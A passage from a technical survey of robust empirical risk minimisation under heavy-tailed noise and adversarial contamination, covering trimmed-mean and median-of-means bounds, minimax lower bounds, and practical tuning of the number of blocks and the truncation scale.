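Let κ_p be the largest value, over all f in F, of the p-th moment norm of ηh(Z) − E ηh(Z), divided by r. If the noise is independent of Z and has mean zero, κ_p is the p-th moment norm of η multiplied by the largest ratio between the p-th moment norm of h(Z) and r. Both the noise and the predictors therefore need p moments. Theorem 4.1 of Oliveira and Resende bounds the distance from f̂ to f*, with failure probability e^(-s), by a constant times

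critical radius + θ₀²·[min over 1 ≤ q ≤ 2 of κ_q((s + log 3)/N)^(1−1/q) + min over p ≥ 1 of κ_p ε^(1−1/p)].

The excess risk is at most slightly more than the square of the full bound.

The contamination term comes from the trimmed mean's error on a single variable, which is of order ε^(1−1/p) times that variable's p-th moment norm. For a predictor at distance r, the multiplier part has a p-th moment norm of at most 2κ_pr, so outliers can shift its estimated mean by about

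κ_p·r·ε^(1−1/p).

To make f look better than f*, this shift must outweigh the quadratic part, which is of order r² when θ₀ is a constant. Setting the two equal gives r of order κ_p ε^(1−1/p), and hence an excess risk of order

r² = κ_p² ε^(2−2/p).

When the learner estimates each predictor's whole loss, the error does not shrink with r, so the uniform argument gives a rate of ε^(1−1/p) for the excess risk, where p is the number of finite moments of the loss. Comparing predictors in pairs improves this rate because the error is squared and p is replaced by the number of finite moments of the noise, which is twice the number for the squared loss.

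The one-covariate regression gives a simple check, because estimating its coefficient amounts to estimating the mean of Zη. This estimate has an unavoidable error of order ε^(1−1/p), and the excess risk is the square of that error. Oliveira and Resende use a similar reduction to show that the dependence on ε in their bound is optimal.

The table gives the powers of ε for squared loss, assuming that the covariates have enough moments and satisfy the conditions of each theorem. The entries for the direct minimiser come from the fast-rate theorems of Mathieu and Minsker rather than the uniform argument. When the noise has four moments, the loss has two, and Theorem 2.2 improves the uniform argument's ε^(1/2) to ε^(2/3).

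| Finite moments of the noise | Direct minimiser (Theorems 2.2 and 2.3) | Min-max median-of-means | Min-max trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | not covered | ε | ε |
| 4 | ε^(2/3) | ε | ε^(3/2) |
| 8 | ε^(3/4) | ε | ε^(7/4) |

With 10,000 points, 10 outliers, 25 coefficients, s = 9.2 and four noise moments, the trimmed-mean terms d/N, s/N and ε^(3/2) are 0.0025, 0.0009 and 0.00003, so the outliers hardly affect the total. The outlier term is 0.001 for the min-max median-of-means, and would be 0.0056 for the direct minimiser even with eight noise moments.

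These figures omit the constants, which are again very large. The proven bound on the distance has a factor of 49,152, so the excess-risk bound has the square of that, about 2.4 billion. The learner needs only s and an upper bound on ε to compute the estimator. The noise level, the critical radius and θ₀ appear only in the guarantee.

The exponent 2 − 2/p should extend to the convex losses with bounded slope, although Oliveira and Resende do not state this. If the p-th moment norm of h(Z) is at most a constant times r, applying their uniform bound for trimmed means to the loss differences within distance r of f* gives a contamination error of order Λr·ε^(1−1/p). Under the local Bernstein condition, the expected loss difference at distance r from f* is at least r²/A. Balancing these two quantities gives an excess risk of order AΛ²ε^(2−2/p), and the earlier convexity argument covers predictors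 farther from f*.

### Why regression tolerates only a limited fraction of outliers

Theorem 4.1 requires ε to be below about 1/(144θ₀²), even though a median can withstand contamination of nearly one half. For Gaussian covariates, 10,000 points and a failure probability of 0.0001, the exact condition allows at most 40 outliers, or 0.4% of the data, which is less than the 1% contamination in many of the earlier examples.

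The limit comes from the proof, in which Oliveira and Resende replace h(Z)² with a smaller function that levels off just below 2r². The expectation of this function is at least 5r²/(16θ₀²). If φ is the fraction of points dropped at each end, trimming and outliers can reduce the estimate by about 12φr². Both quantities are proportional to r², so moving farther from f* does not help, and the proof works only if φ is small compared with 1/θ₀².

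Oliveira and Resende also show that every method has a limit of this order. Suppose the covariate vector is Gaussian with probability p and zero otherwise. Only the nonzero points contain information about the coefficients. With p = 0.005, a sample of 10,000 has about 50 such points, and an adversary who can replace 100 points can set the covariates to zero in all of them and reduce their responses to noise. The sample then looks as if every coefficient were zero, whatever the true values are. In this family θ₀² = π/(2p), so the attack works once ε reaches 2p = π/θ₀², which is about 450 times the fraction that Theorem 4.1 allows.

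An adversary who can only add points can do similar damage. For each informative point, the adversary adds one generated with the negated coefficients. Nobody can then tell the true coefficients from their negatives, so the error grows without limit as the coefficients grow.

Bounded predictors limit this damage. If all predictors in F lie within b of one another and the truth belongs to F, hiding a region of probability ε adds at most b²ε to the excess risk. The theorems of Mathieu and Minsker therefore do not need a small-ball condition for such classes. The same example explains why their two-step procedure reaches only order ε, while the rate ε^(2−2/p) requires θ₀ to stay bounded.

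### A loss without curvature

Squared loss supplies the term r² automatically. Lecué and Neirac (2023), in *Learning with a linear loss function*, study a loss with no curvature. The learner chooses a vector z from a set 𝒵 to maximise the expected value of X·z, so the loss is −X·z. Problems such as sparse principal component analysis, which looks for a few variables that explain much of the variation in the data, take this form when matrices replace the vectors.

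Lecué and Neirac again use the min-max median-of-means, now under strong contamination. The set 𝒵 must contain the segment from each of its points to the best one, z*. The number of blocks, k, must be at least 100 times the number of outliers. The failure probability is exp(−72k/625), so 80 blocks are enough to bring it below 0.0001.

Without any curvature assumption, the excess risk is at most the smallest x for which two conditions hold. First, the expected fluctuations of the loss differences among vectors with excess risk up to x must be below a small fraction of x. Second, the largest standard deviation of those loss differences, multiplied by about 113√(k/N), must be at most x.

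The second condition determines whether the rate is slow or fast. If the standard deviation stays near σ however small x is, the condition gives x of order σ√(k/N). If the standard deviation is at most D√x, as under the Bernstein condition, x is of order D²k/N. With k proportional to O, contamination therefore adds a term of order √ε to the rate in the first case and of order ε in the second.

The shape of 𝒵 can provide that link even though the loss is linear. Let 𝒵 be the unit ball and let μ be the mean of X. The best vector z* points in the direction of μ and has length 1. For every other z in the ball,

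excess risk = ‖μ‖ − μ·z ≥ (‖μ‖/2)·‖z − z*‖².

The curved boundary of the ball takes the place of a curved loss. If X has variance at most 1 in every direction, the Bernstein condition holds with D² = 2/‖μ‖, which is 4 when μ has length 0.5. As μ approaches zero, all vectors in the ball perform almost equally well and D² grows without limit, as in the earlier example with two constant predictors. Lecué and Neirac state separate theorems for cases like this, where the squared distance or another function measures the curvature near z*.

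### Two kinds of proof

For each rival f, the proofs of the median-of-means results in this section count the blocks on which f* has the smaller average loss. Changing one block changes this count by at most one, so standard inequalities for bounded variables apply however heavy the tails are, and O outliers change the count by at most O. The proofs do not require the median to behave like an average, and they use no derivatives. However, they must show that, for every distant rival, f* has the smaller average loss on most blocks. To do this, they use the small-ball condition for squared loss, the local Bernstein condition for losses with bounded slope, and the condition on fluctuations and variance for linear loss. In all three cases, they also use convexity, or the weaker segment condition on 𝒵, to reduce distant rivals to nearby ones.

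Mathieu and Minsker's proof instead approximates each robust estimate by a nearly linear expression, so that the errors at f and f* largely cancel. The proof applies to any loss that satisfies the Bernstein condition near f*, without requiring the loss or the class to be convex. It also covers a simpler procedure, which minimises one function of f without searching for the worst competing predictor. But it requires a smooth truncation function and two to four finite moments of the loss itself, and its guarantee for the direct minimiser gives a rate no faster than N^(-3/4).

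Lecué and Lerasle compare predictors in pairs because, they state, minimisers of the median-of-means cannot reach the best fast rates. With a smooth version of the median, however, the direct minimiser's excess risk falls like 1/N in Minsker's large-sample analysis of linear regression. This result holds for one fixed distribution as N tends to infinity, so it does not provide the high-confidence guarantee that the pairwise procedures have at finite N.

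The trimmed-mean proof combines features of both. A point counts as bad if it is an outlier or if its multiplier part exceeds a level M. If there are no more bad points than the number dropped at each end, the trimmed mean of the contaminated sample differs from an ordinary average of truncated clean terms by at most a fixed multiple of φ times the truncation levels. This bound holds for every pair of quadratic and multiplier parts at once, and it requires neither smoothness nor independence among the points the adversary leaves unchanged. With M of order κ_p·r·ε^(-1/p), few clean points have multiplier parts above M, and εM is again of order κ_p·r·ε^(1−1/p).

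## The best possible rates and how they depend on the tails

The excess-risk bounds so far contain contamination terms ranging from √ε to ε^(7/4). A minimax lower bound shows whether any procedure, known or not, could have a smaller one. The quantity it bounds from below is

inf over procedures f̂ of the sup over f*, data distributions and adversaries of E[L(f̂) − L(f*)].

If this quantity is at least x, every procedure has an average excess risk of at least x in some case that the assumptions allow. The bad case can depend on the procedure, sample size and ε, so the bound doesn't imply that every distribution is hard. Allowing heavier tails or a stronger adversary cannot decrease the quantity. A rate is optimal if some procedure's upper bound matches the lower bound, up to constants, under the same assumptions.

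### From one mean to regression

The min-max trimmed means of Oliveira and Resende have the best possible exponent, because regression contains the problem of estimating one mean. The simplest case has a constant covariate Z, so that a constant prediction v has an excess risk of (v − E Y)² under squared loss. Minsker's lower bound of order ν_p ε^(1−1/p) for the error in the mean then becomes an excess risk of order

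ν_p² ε^(2−2/p)

whatever the sample size. Here κ_p = ν_p, so this matches the upper bound for trimmed means. With ν_p = 1 and ε = 0.01, the unavoidable excess risk is of order 0.01 for two moments, 0.001 for four and 0.0003 for eight.

The lower bound depends on the choice of covariate. Suppose instead that Z equals ±1 with equal probability and that the noise is independent of Z. Then ZY is symmetric about v*, however skewed the noise is. If two symmetric distributions have variance σ_η² and their distribution functions differ by at most ε, their centres are within order σ_ηε of each other. A procedure that uses this symmetry can therefore reduce the contamination term to order ε². For this covariate, the lower bound ε^(2−2/p) holds only if the noise depends on Z, for example if it is skewed to the right when Z = 1 and to the left when Z = −1.

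Dependence between noise and covariates can also make the problem harder. *Robust Linear Regression* (2020) gives matching upper and lower bounds for data that are hypercontractive of order k, meaning that kth-moment norms are at most a constant times root-mean-square sizes. The contamination term is ε^(2−2/k) if the noise is independent of the covariates and ε^(2−4/k) if the dependence is arbitrary. The difference comes from the multiplier part, because if η and h(Z) each have k moments, their product has k moments under independence, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees only k/2 otherwise. Replacing k with k/2 in the exponent 2 − 2/k gives 2 − 4/k. For k = 4 and ε = 0.01, arbitrary dependence raises the term from 0.001 to 0.01.

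### Lower bounds for other losses

A similar construction covers general losses. Suppose that F contains two predictors, one that always has loss 0 and a worse one that has loss c with probability ε/2 and 0 otherwise. For every point that distinguishes them, the adversary adds one with the two losses exchanged. The combined sample then looks the same whichever predictor is better, so in at least one of the two cases any procedure picks the worse one at least half the time. Picking it gives an excess risk of cε/2.

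The assumptions determine how large c can be. If the losses only need p moments of size ν_p, c can be of order ν_p ε^(-1/p), and the unavoidable excess risk is of order

ν_p ε^(1−1/p).

Without a Bernstein condition, minimising the uniform trimmed means of Oliveira and Resende therefore has the best possible dependence on ε.

The Bernstein condition limits c much more. The loss difference has variance of about c²ε/2 and the excess risk is cε/2, so c can be at most about D². This gives a lower bound of order

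D²ε.

The losses in this example are bounded by D², so assuming more moments cannot remove the term. Assuming moderate kurtosis cannot remove it either, because adding the same random amount to both losses makes their kurtosis moderate without affecting the argument. Order ε is therefore the best possible guarantee for general losses under the Bernstein condition, and Mathieu and Minsker's two-step procedure attains it under the conditions of their simplified bound.

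When the loss is only assumed to be convex, the excess risk can be of order √ε rather than ε. *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) gives upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors for convex losses whose gradients have bounded covariance. A linear loss shows how the √ε arises. Let the loss be −vX with |v| ≤ R, where X has standard deviation σ. The best v is R if X has a positive mean and −R if the mean is negative. Contamination can hide the sign of a mean of order σ√ε, so the excess risk can be of order Rσ√ε. Under squared loss, the excess risk is the square of the error in the mean, so the same uncertainty adds only order σ²ε.

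### The optimal rate when the noise has finite variance

Li and Neykov found the best rate for squared loss under strong contamination when the noise has only a finite variance. Their upper and lower bounds match for every class that satisfies their conditions, not just for the hardest one. The conditions are:

- The class F is star-shaped, which means that it contains one predictor, the centre, whose straight-line path to every other predictor stays in F. Every convex class is star-shaped, and so are some nonconvex ones.
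- The true regression function f* belongs to F. The noise may depend on Z, but E[η | Z] = 0 and E[η² | Z] ≤ σ_η².
- For all f and g in F and every integer q ≥ 2, E|f(Z) − g(Z)|^(2q) ≤ (q!/2)·b^(2q−2)·E(f(Z) − g(Z))².
- The learner knows the distribution of Z, or at least a norm that agrees with the root-mean-square distance up to constants. For linear regression, the ordinary distance between coefficient vectors is enough if the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix lie between known positive constants.

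The moment condition holds whenever no two predictors differ by more than b at any point. With q = 2, it gives E h(Z)⁴ ≤ b²·E h(Z)² for h = f − f*, so it implies the Bernstein condition with the same constant as for bounded predictors.

Let diam be the largest distance between two predictors in F. The best possible average excess risk is, up to constants that depend on b and σ_η,

min(max(r*², ε), diam²).

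The rate is capped at diam² because the error from choosing any member of F is at most diam². The radius r*, which Li and Neykov write as η*, is the largest r for which Nr² ≤ H(r), where H(r) is the local entropy of F at radius r. This is the logarithm of the largest number of predictors from F that fit in a ball of radius r, centred anywhere in F, while staying at least r/c apart, for a fixed large constant c.

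This definition compares the information in the sample with the amount needed to identify the predictor that generated it. With Gaussian noise, N observations provide at most about Nr²/(2σ_η²) units of this information when the predictor lies in a ball of radius r. Identifying one of e^(H(r)) candidates takes about H(r) units. If the sample provides much less, Fano's inequality implies an excess risk of order r². In a linear class with d coefficients, H(r) is of order d for every r up to the diameter, so r*² is of order d/N, like the critical radius δ̄.

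### Why contamination costs ε in every such class

Li and Neykov prove the ε part of the lower bound with two regression functions whose noise distributions depend on the covariate. A simplified version of their construction shows why the shape of the class is irrelevant. In one case, f* = 0 and every response is 0. In the other, f* = h, and the response at z is σ_η²/h(z) with probability h(z)²/σ_η² and 0 otherwise. Its mean is then h(z), as required, and its variance is at most σ_η². (Where |h(z)| exceeds σ_η, the response is simply h(z).)

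Only the nonzero responses distinguish the two cases, and on average they make up at most E h(Z)²/σ_η² of the data, which is at most ε/2 when E h(Z)² = εσ_η²/2. With 10,000 points and ε = 0.01, about 50 responses distinguish the cases, and an adversary who may replace 100 points can set them all to zero. The excess risk is therefore of order σ_η²ε. A star-shaped class always contains two functions at the required distance unless its diameter is smaller than that distance, in which case the diameter limits the excess risk.

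Well-behaved noise doesn't always help. Li and Neykov give an example with Gaussian noise, Z uniform on [0, 1], and predictors that equal a constant θ between 0 and 1 on an interval [0, t] and 0 elsewhere. The adversary erases all the data in [0, ε/2], so the learner cannot tell whether f* is 0 or 1 there. This gives a lower bound of

(ε/16)·(1 − e^(−εN/6)).

An adversary who can only add points can instead pair each point in the interval with one from the opposite case. Therefore, for classes whose functions can change on a small region, a rate of ε is optimal even with Gaussian noise and additive contamination.

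The bound on the noise variance has to hold conditionally on Z. Li and Neykov show this with an example that has no outliers and concentrates the noise where two predictors differ. Suppose that f* is either 0 or 1 on [0, 0.01] and that all the noise falls in this interval. An overall noise variance of 1/2 then allows a variance of 50 inside it. A sample of 10,000 has about 100 points there, and their average response has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the learner cannot reliably distinguish 0 from 1. Choosing wrongly gives an excess risk of 0.01. As N grows, the excess risk in the worst case of this kind is of order N^(-1/2), while r*² is at most of order log(N)/N.

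### How a tree of comparisons attains the rate

The matching procedure searches F at progressively finer scales. It builds a tree in which each level covers F more finely than the one above, and moves from the root to the most promising child at each step. For two candidates f and g, it applies a trimmed mean to the normalised loss difference

[(Y − f(Z))² − (Y − g(Z))²]/(root-mean-square distance between f and g).

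Dividing by the distance between f and g keeps the standard deviation of this quantity at most a constant multiple of √(b² + σ_η²), however close f and g are. The trimmed mean therefore has an error of order √ε + √(s/N), with constants that depend on b and σ_η. If g is much closer to f* than f is, the true mean is of the same order as the distance between f and g. The comparison is reliable once this distance is well above √ε, and a distance of order √ε corresponds to an excess risk of order ε.

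Comparisons may not be transitive, since f can beat g, g can beat h, and h can beat f. The procedure therefore scores each candidate by its distance to the farthest rival that beats it, ignoring rivals too close to compare reliably, and moves to the candidate with the lowest score. At scale r, a given comparison fails with a probability that is exponentially small in Nr². The number of comparisons depends only on how many candidates fit near the current one, so the rate contains local entropy instead of the size of the whole class. The theorem requires ε ≤ 1/64.

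### What lighter tails change

Li and Neykov also study noise and predictor differences with sub-Gaussian tails. For every q ≥ 1, the qth-moment norm of f(Z) − g(Z) must be at most a constant times √q times its root-mean-square size, and the noise must satisfy the same kind of condition. The contamination term in the upper bound then falls from ε to

ε² log²(e/ε),

while the lower bound contains ε². The class must also have a known bound on its diameter. This is partly because the risk is an average over samples, and even a very rare sample without useful information adds a term proportional to diam².

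The lower bound holds even for Gaussian noise. Shifting a normal response by h changes the probability of any event by at most |h|/(2σ_η). So if two regression functions are σ_ηε apart, the adversary needs to change only a fraction of about ε/2 of the responses to make the samples identical. The upper bound has logarithms because the loss difference contains products of two sub-Gaussian variables, which have heavier, sub-exponential tails.

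Li and Neykov leave open whether either logarithm can be removed. At least one is necessary if F contains the constants and the noise can have any sub-Gaussian distribution. The problem then includes mean estimation, for which Lugosi and Mendelson showed that an error of order σ_ηε√log(1/ε) can be unavoidable. The squared error is of order σ_η²ε² log(1/ε). With σ_η = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.0005, which lies between the two published bounds of 0.0001 and 0.0031.

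### Sparse linear regression

Sparse regression shows how the parts of the rate combine. Suppose that the d covariates are independent standard normal variables and at most m coefficients are nonzero. The class is not convex, because the average of two vectors with m nonzero coefficients can have 2m, but it is star-shaped about zero, because shrinking a vector adds no nonzero coefficients.

To bound the local entropy, first choose which m coefficients may be nonzero. There are at most (ed/m)^m choices. For each choice, a ball of radius r in m dimensions holds at most (1 + 2c)^m points that are r/c apart. The logarithm of the product is of order m·log(ed/m) for every r, and Li and Neykov cite a packing of the same order from below. When this is smaller than the squared diameter,

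r*² is of order m·log(ed/m)/N.

With 5 nonzero coefficients out of 1,000 and 10,000 points, this is about 0.0031. If the noise has only a finite variance, contamination starts to dominate at about 31 outliers. With 50 outliers, ε is 0.005, and the rate is also 0.005 if constants are set to 1. If the noise is sub-Gaussian, the contamination term for the same 50 outliers is between 0.000025 and 0.001, so the rate stays at 0.0031 and the upper and lower bounds agree.

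Increasing the sample to a million points at the same ε reduces r*² to about 0.00003. The finite-variance rate stays at 0.005, but the sub-Gaussian bounds become 0.00003 and 0.001, so the unresolved logarithms matter more as the sample grows.

### Comparing the published rates

The table gives the contamination terms for squared loss, with all constants and moment norms set to 1. The moments listed are those of the noise, so four moments of the loss appear as eight.

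| Procedure | Noise moments | Bernstein condition | Contamination term | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising uniform trimmed means | 4 | Not needed | √ε | 0.1 |
| Minimising uniform trimmed means | 8 | Not needed | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 |
| Direct minimiser, Theorem 2.2 | 4 | Needed | ε^(2/3) | 0.046 |
| Direct minimiser, Theorem 2.3 | 8 | Needed | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 |
| Two-step procedure, Theorem 2.4 | 8 | Needed | ε | 0.01 |
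| Min-max median-of-means | 2 | Small-ball condition instead | ε | 0.01 |
| Tree of comparisons | 2 | Implied by other conditions | ε | 0.01 |
| Min-max trimmed mean | 4 | Small-ball condition instead | ε^(3/2) | 0.001 |
| Min-max trimmed mean | 8 | Small-ball condition instead | ε^(7/4) | 0.0003 |
| Tree of comparisons | Sub-Gaussian | Implied by other conditions | ε² log²(e/ε) | 0.0031 |
| Lower bound for any procedure | Sub-Gaussian | Not applicable | ε² | 0.0001 |

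Some of these theorems don't cover ε = 0.01. For Gaussian covariates, the min-max trimmed mean theorem holds only up to about ε = 0.004. Li and Neykov's sub-Gaussian theorem requires ε to be at most 1/128, and possibly smaller. Their sub-Gaussian term looks worse than the four-moment term ε^(3/2) only because the table sets κ₄ to 1. The logarithms reflect how κ_p grows with p. If κ_p equals p, the four-moment term is 16ε^(3/2), which is 0.016 at ε = 0.01.

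With eight noise moments, the direct minimiser improves on the uniform trimmed means only in its dependence on N. With 25 coefficients, d/N falls to 0.032 at about 800 points, but the slow-rate term √(d/N) reaches that value only at 25,000. For samples much larger than 25,000, the same contamination term dominates both bounds, so the Bernstein condition barely improves the guarantee.

The exponent 3/4 is not optimal under the Bernstein condition, since the two-step procedure achieves the rate ε under the same moment assumption. The direct minimiser may still perform better than its published bound. A minimax lower bound can't settle this, because it applies to the best procedure and not to the direct minimiser in particular.

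The two-step rate equals the best possible rate under finite variance, but its theorem for squared loss requires eight noise moments. Under that assumption, the min-max trimmed mean can reach ε^(7/4). At ε = 0.004, which is within the trimmed mean's range for Gaussian covariates, this rate is about 0.00006, compared with 0.004 for the two-step procedure. The improvement requires a convex class and a bounded small-ball constant θ₀. Without a bound on θ₀, a rate of ε can be the best possible however many moments the noise has. The two-step rate is therefore optimal as a guarantee for all problems that satisfy the Bernstein condition, but not for linear regression with well-spread covariates.

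### Where upper and lower bounds do not meet

Li and Neykov leave open the cases between finite variance and sub-Gaussian tails. Oliveira and Resende cover these cases for convex classes that satisfy the small-ball condition, but the class in sparse regression isn't convex. The tree of comparisons should give a rate of ε^(2−2/p) if the noise has p conditional moments and the (2p)th-moment norms of the predictor differences are at most a constant times their root-mean-square sizes. The normalised loss differences then have p moments, so the trimmed mean's contamination error is of order ε^(1−1/p). Li and Neykov's moment condition for finite-variance noise is too weak for this, because it allows narrow predictor differences with relatively large higher moments.

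Smooth functions are another unresolved case. For functions of m variables with smoothness of order α, Li and Neykov obtain

max(N^(−2α/(2α+m)), ε)

for a class of fixed size. This is optimal over all noise distributions with bounded conditional variance. If the noise is Gaussian, their sub-Gaussian theorem still doesn't apply, because the class contains narrow bumps. They note that Gao obtained ε² for a related class of functions of one variable, with Gaussian noise and Huber contamination.

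Under strong contamination, ε² isn't always attainable in higher dimensions. An adversary can erase all the data in a cube that has probability of order ε and sides of order ε^(1/m). A bump inside that cube can reach a height of order ε^(α/m), so hiding it costs an excess risk of order

ε^(1+2α/m).

For α = 1 and m = 4, this is ε^(3/2). At ε = 0.01 it equals 0.001, which is ten times ε² and a tenth of the upper bound ε.

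## Computing robust minimisers, tuning them and testing them on data

The theorems about robust ERM apply to predictors that exactly minimise a robust objective. That objective is usually not convex, even when the loss is, so the available algorithms search for a local minimum and may not return the exact minimiser.

A median of losses can have more than one local minimum, even with three data points. Suppose the responses are 0, 4 and 10, and the learner predicts a constant v by minimising the median of the three squared losses. This is median-of-means with blocks of one point. At v = 2 the losses are 4, 4 and 64, with median 4. At v = 7 they are 49, 9 and 9, with median 9. Between these local minima, the median rises to 25 at v = 5. Descent from v = 6 therefore ends at 7, although the median loss is lower at 2. The average of the three losses has only one minimum, at about v = 4.67.

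Mathieu and Minsker describe their methods as combining strong guarantees with good numerical performance, but they prove the guarantees for the exact minimiser and obtain the numerical results with gradient descent. The fast-rate proofs would also hold for any output f̃ with L̂(f̃) ≤ L̂(f*), but a learner who does not know f* cannot check this condition.

A weaker guarantee survives if the descent starts at a predictor f₀ and ends at an f̃ with a smaller robust estimate. The argument behind the slow rates then gives

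L(f̃) ≤ L(f₀) + 2 sup_f |L̂(f) − L(f)|.

The descent cannot do much damage to a good starting predictor, but nothing ensures that it will rescue a bad one.

### The gradient of a robust risk

Write L̂(v) for the robust estimate at the coefficient vector v. Differentiating the equation that defines it gives

∇L̂(v) = Σ_j w_j ∇L_j(v) / Σ_j w_j, where w_j = ρ″(√n(L_j(v) − L̂(v))/Δ).

With Huber's function, w_j is 1 if the average loss of block j lies within Δ/√n of L̂(v), and 0 otherwise. The gradient is then the plain average of the gradients of the blocks inside that range. For the earlier block averages 2, 26 and 5, Δ = 6 gives L̂ = 5.23 and Δ/√n = 3.46, so the first and third blocks contribute. With Δ = 3, only the third block contributes.

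The basic algorithm of Mathieu and Minsker repeats a few steps:

1. Split the data into k blocks and choose a starting vector, a step size and Δ.
2. Compute L̂(v) at the current v by repeatedly taking weighted averages of the block losses.
3. Average the gradients of the blocks whose losses lie within the range.
4. Move v a small distance against this gradient, and return to step 2.

For linear predictors, computing the gradients takes order Nd operations per step, as in ordinary gradient descent. The extra work is a search for one number, L̂(v).

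The range restricts losses but not gradients. In a regression with one covariate, an outlier with Z = 1,000 and a residual of 1 has a loss of only 1, but the gradient of that loss has size 2,000. Moving v by 0.01 changes the residual by 10, so the outlier's loss soon leaves the range. By then, one large step may have moved v towards a different local minimum.

### Reshuffling the blocks

Splitting the data into fixed blocks wastes clean points. If 30 of 600 points are outliers and the learner uses 100 blocks of six, about 27 blocks contain an outlier. These blocks also contain about 130 clean points, and the algorithm ignores those in any block that an outlier pushes out of range.

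The permutation-invariant estimate avoids this by using every possible block of n points. Computing it exactly is infeasible because 600 points have about 1.5·10²¹ subsets of size ten. Mathieu and Minsker approximate it by randomly shuffling the data before each step and forming new blocks. A clean point then shares a block with an outlier in only some steps.

Mathieu and Minsker give every shuffle the same probability. This is much faster than an unbiased version, which would favour shuffles that put more blocks inside the range. They report that reshuffling never performed worse than the fixed split and often did significantly better, at the same computational complexity.

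The conjecture that the permutation-invariant estimate also has a smaller variance in large samples remains open. Minsker cites preliminary evidence that, in some special cases, the permutation-invariant estimate of a single expected loss has the same limiting variance as the sample mean. The closest existing result, by DiCiccio and Romano, requires blocks to be small compared with the number of blocks, whereas Minsker's theorem for the direct minimiser with a fixed split requires them to be large. Covering large blocks would probably need new theory for averages over all subsets of a growing size.

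### How much accuracy robustness costs on clean data

In linear regression on clean data, the direct minimiser with Δ = σ has about 1.46 times the limiting variance of least squares. Minsker's formula also shows how quickly this cost falls at larger scales. With large blocks and a smooth ρ very close to Huber's function, the ratio is

1/P(|G| ≤ Δ/σ),

where G is standard normal. It falls to about 1.05 at Δ = 2σ and 1.003 at Δ = 3σ. Doubling Δ therefore removes most of the loss of accuracy, but it also doubles the maximum influence of an outlier.

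The min-max version avoids this drawback at any fixed Δ. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the usual regularity conditions hold, it matches the maximum likelihood estimator in the limit. It also needs weaker assumptions, roughly that the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters has a finite second moment. The direct minimiser needs 2 + τ moments, for some τ between 0 and 1, and the number of blocks k must grow more slowly than n^τ. Even with τ = 1, this suggests using well under 100 blocks for 10,000 points. Minsker's consistency theorem for the direct minimiser also requires the losses to have finite variance, which seems unavoidable.

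Outliers change the picture. In the later version of the paper, Minsker shows that the squared distance between the min-max estimate and the true parameters is at most slightly above order

max(1/N, O√n/N).

For one outlier, 10,000 points and blocks of 100, this is 0.001 instead of 0.0001. To Minsker's knowledge, the normal limit does not hold under contamination. The theorem also does not cover the classical median-of-means, for which simulations by Minsker and Yao suggest that the limit is not normal even on clean data.

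### Choosing the number of blocks

Mathieu and Minsker tested the rule that the number of blocks k should exceed 2O on 570 clean points from the model Y = 10Z + noise, with Z uniform on [−3, 3] and standard normal noise. They added 30 outliers near Z = 24, Y = 24, which reduce the least-squares slope from 10 to about 1.8. Over 500 simulated samples, the mean squared error of the reshuffled method fell significantly once k exceeded 60 and stayed stable up to about k = 100.

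The rule allows for the worst case, in which every outlier lands in a different block. A random split into 60 blocks of ten typically puts outliers in only about 24 of them. Those blocks all have very large losses at the true slope, so the median of all 60 block averages is at about the 83rd percentile of the clean ones. With 100 blocks, it is at about the 68th. A clean majority is therefore enough to keep the median within the range of the clean block averages, and a larger majority reduces the bias.

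### Choosing the truncation scale

In the same simulation, Mathieu and Minsker varied Δ with k fixed at 61, 91 or 151. The error was smallest when Δ was around 100, about 70 times the standard deviation of the clean losses at the true slope. At larger values, the method began to behave like least squares.

Such a large Δ works here because the outliers are easy to separate. At the true slope, each has a loss of about 46,700. With 91 blocks of about six points, one outlier raises its block's average to about 7,800, while the range extends only 41 on either side of the estimate. The gradient therefore depends only on the blocks without outliers. An adversary who knew Δ could choose milder outliers that stay inside the range.

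The learner can set Δ from the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the block averages from their median. Dividing the MAD by 0.6745 estimates the standard deviation of a block average if the averages are normal, and multiplying the result by √n gives an estimate of σ. Mathieu and Minsker start Δ at a small value such as 0.1, update it over about ten steps and then fix it. Their printed formula and the one in Minsker's later paper both omit the factor √n, which would make the range √n times too narrow if the formula were used as printed.

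This rule suits large blocks better than single points. If the noise is standard normal, the squared loss at the true coefficients has a standard deviation of 1.41, but the MAD rule applied to single losses gives only about 0.62 because the losses are so skewed. In theory, single points with 1% contamination needed a Δ several times larger than σ, not smaller. Minsker also notes that the theorems do not cover a Δ that depends on the data.

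### Cross-validation on corrupted data

Mathieu and Minsker tuned k and Δ by cross-validation in their classification experiments. Cross-validation compares settings on a held-out part of the sample, which also contains outliers. Choosing the predictor with the lowest ordinary average loss on that part can therefore select the wrong one.

In the simulated regression, suppose that a held-out set of 60 points contains three of the outliers near (24, 24). The true slope of 10 has an average loss of about 2,330 on this set, nearly all of it from those three points. The corrupted least-squares slope of 1.8 has an average loss of about 210, so validation would select it. Dropping the three largest and three smallest losses for each predictor reverses the ranking, with averages of about 1 for the true slope and 200 for the least-squares slope. The validation score must therefore be robust as well,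 and computing it requires some bound on the number of outliers.

### When the contamination level is unknown

In principle, Catoni's way of handling an unknown variance also works for an unknown ε. The learner lists candidate values ε₁ < ε₂ < …, computes a predictor f̂_j for each, and draws a ball around f̂_j whose radius r_j is the proven bound on its distance from f*. It then chooses the smallest j whose ball intersects the ball of every larger candidate.

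If ε_m is the smallest candidate that is at least the true ε, then with high probability f* lies in every ball from m onwards. These balls therefore all intersect, so the learner chooses some j ≤ m. The balls around f̂_j and f̂_m intersect, so the distance from f̂_j to f* is at most r_j + 2r_m ≤ 3r_m. Not knowing ε therefore increases the error bound by a factor of three.

The method is difficult to apply because the learner must know the radii, including their constants. The proven constant for the min-max trimmed mean is so large that, at realistic sample sizes, the balls would always intersect and the method would choose the smallest candidate, however many outliers there were.

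The two-step procedure has a similar problem with δ′, the bound on the excess risk of its first predictor. For min-max estimators, Minsker suggests applying the MAD rule in practice to the block averages of loss differences. The resulting scale shrinks as the two predictors approach each other, so the learner does not need δ′ to set it, though no theorem covers this choice either.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train pairs of language models with noisy rewards and need the mean reward of each batch. They consider cross-validation and methods like Catoni's too slow for this purpose, so they estimate the shape and scale of a robust loss from the data by maximum likelihood. They minimise this loss within each block of the batch and take the median of the block estimates. They report better results than with the ordinary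 batch mean on mathematical reasoning and drone navigation. Their formula still divides by the standard deviation of the batch, which a single extreme reward can inflate.

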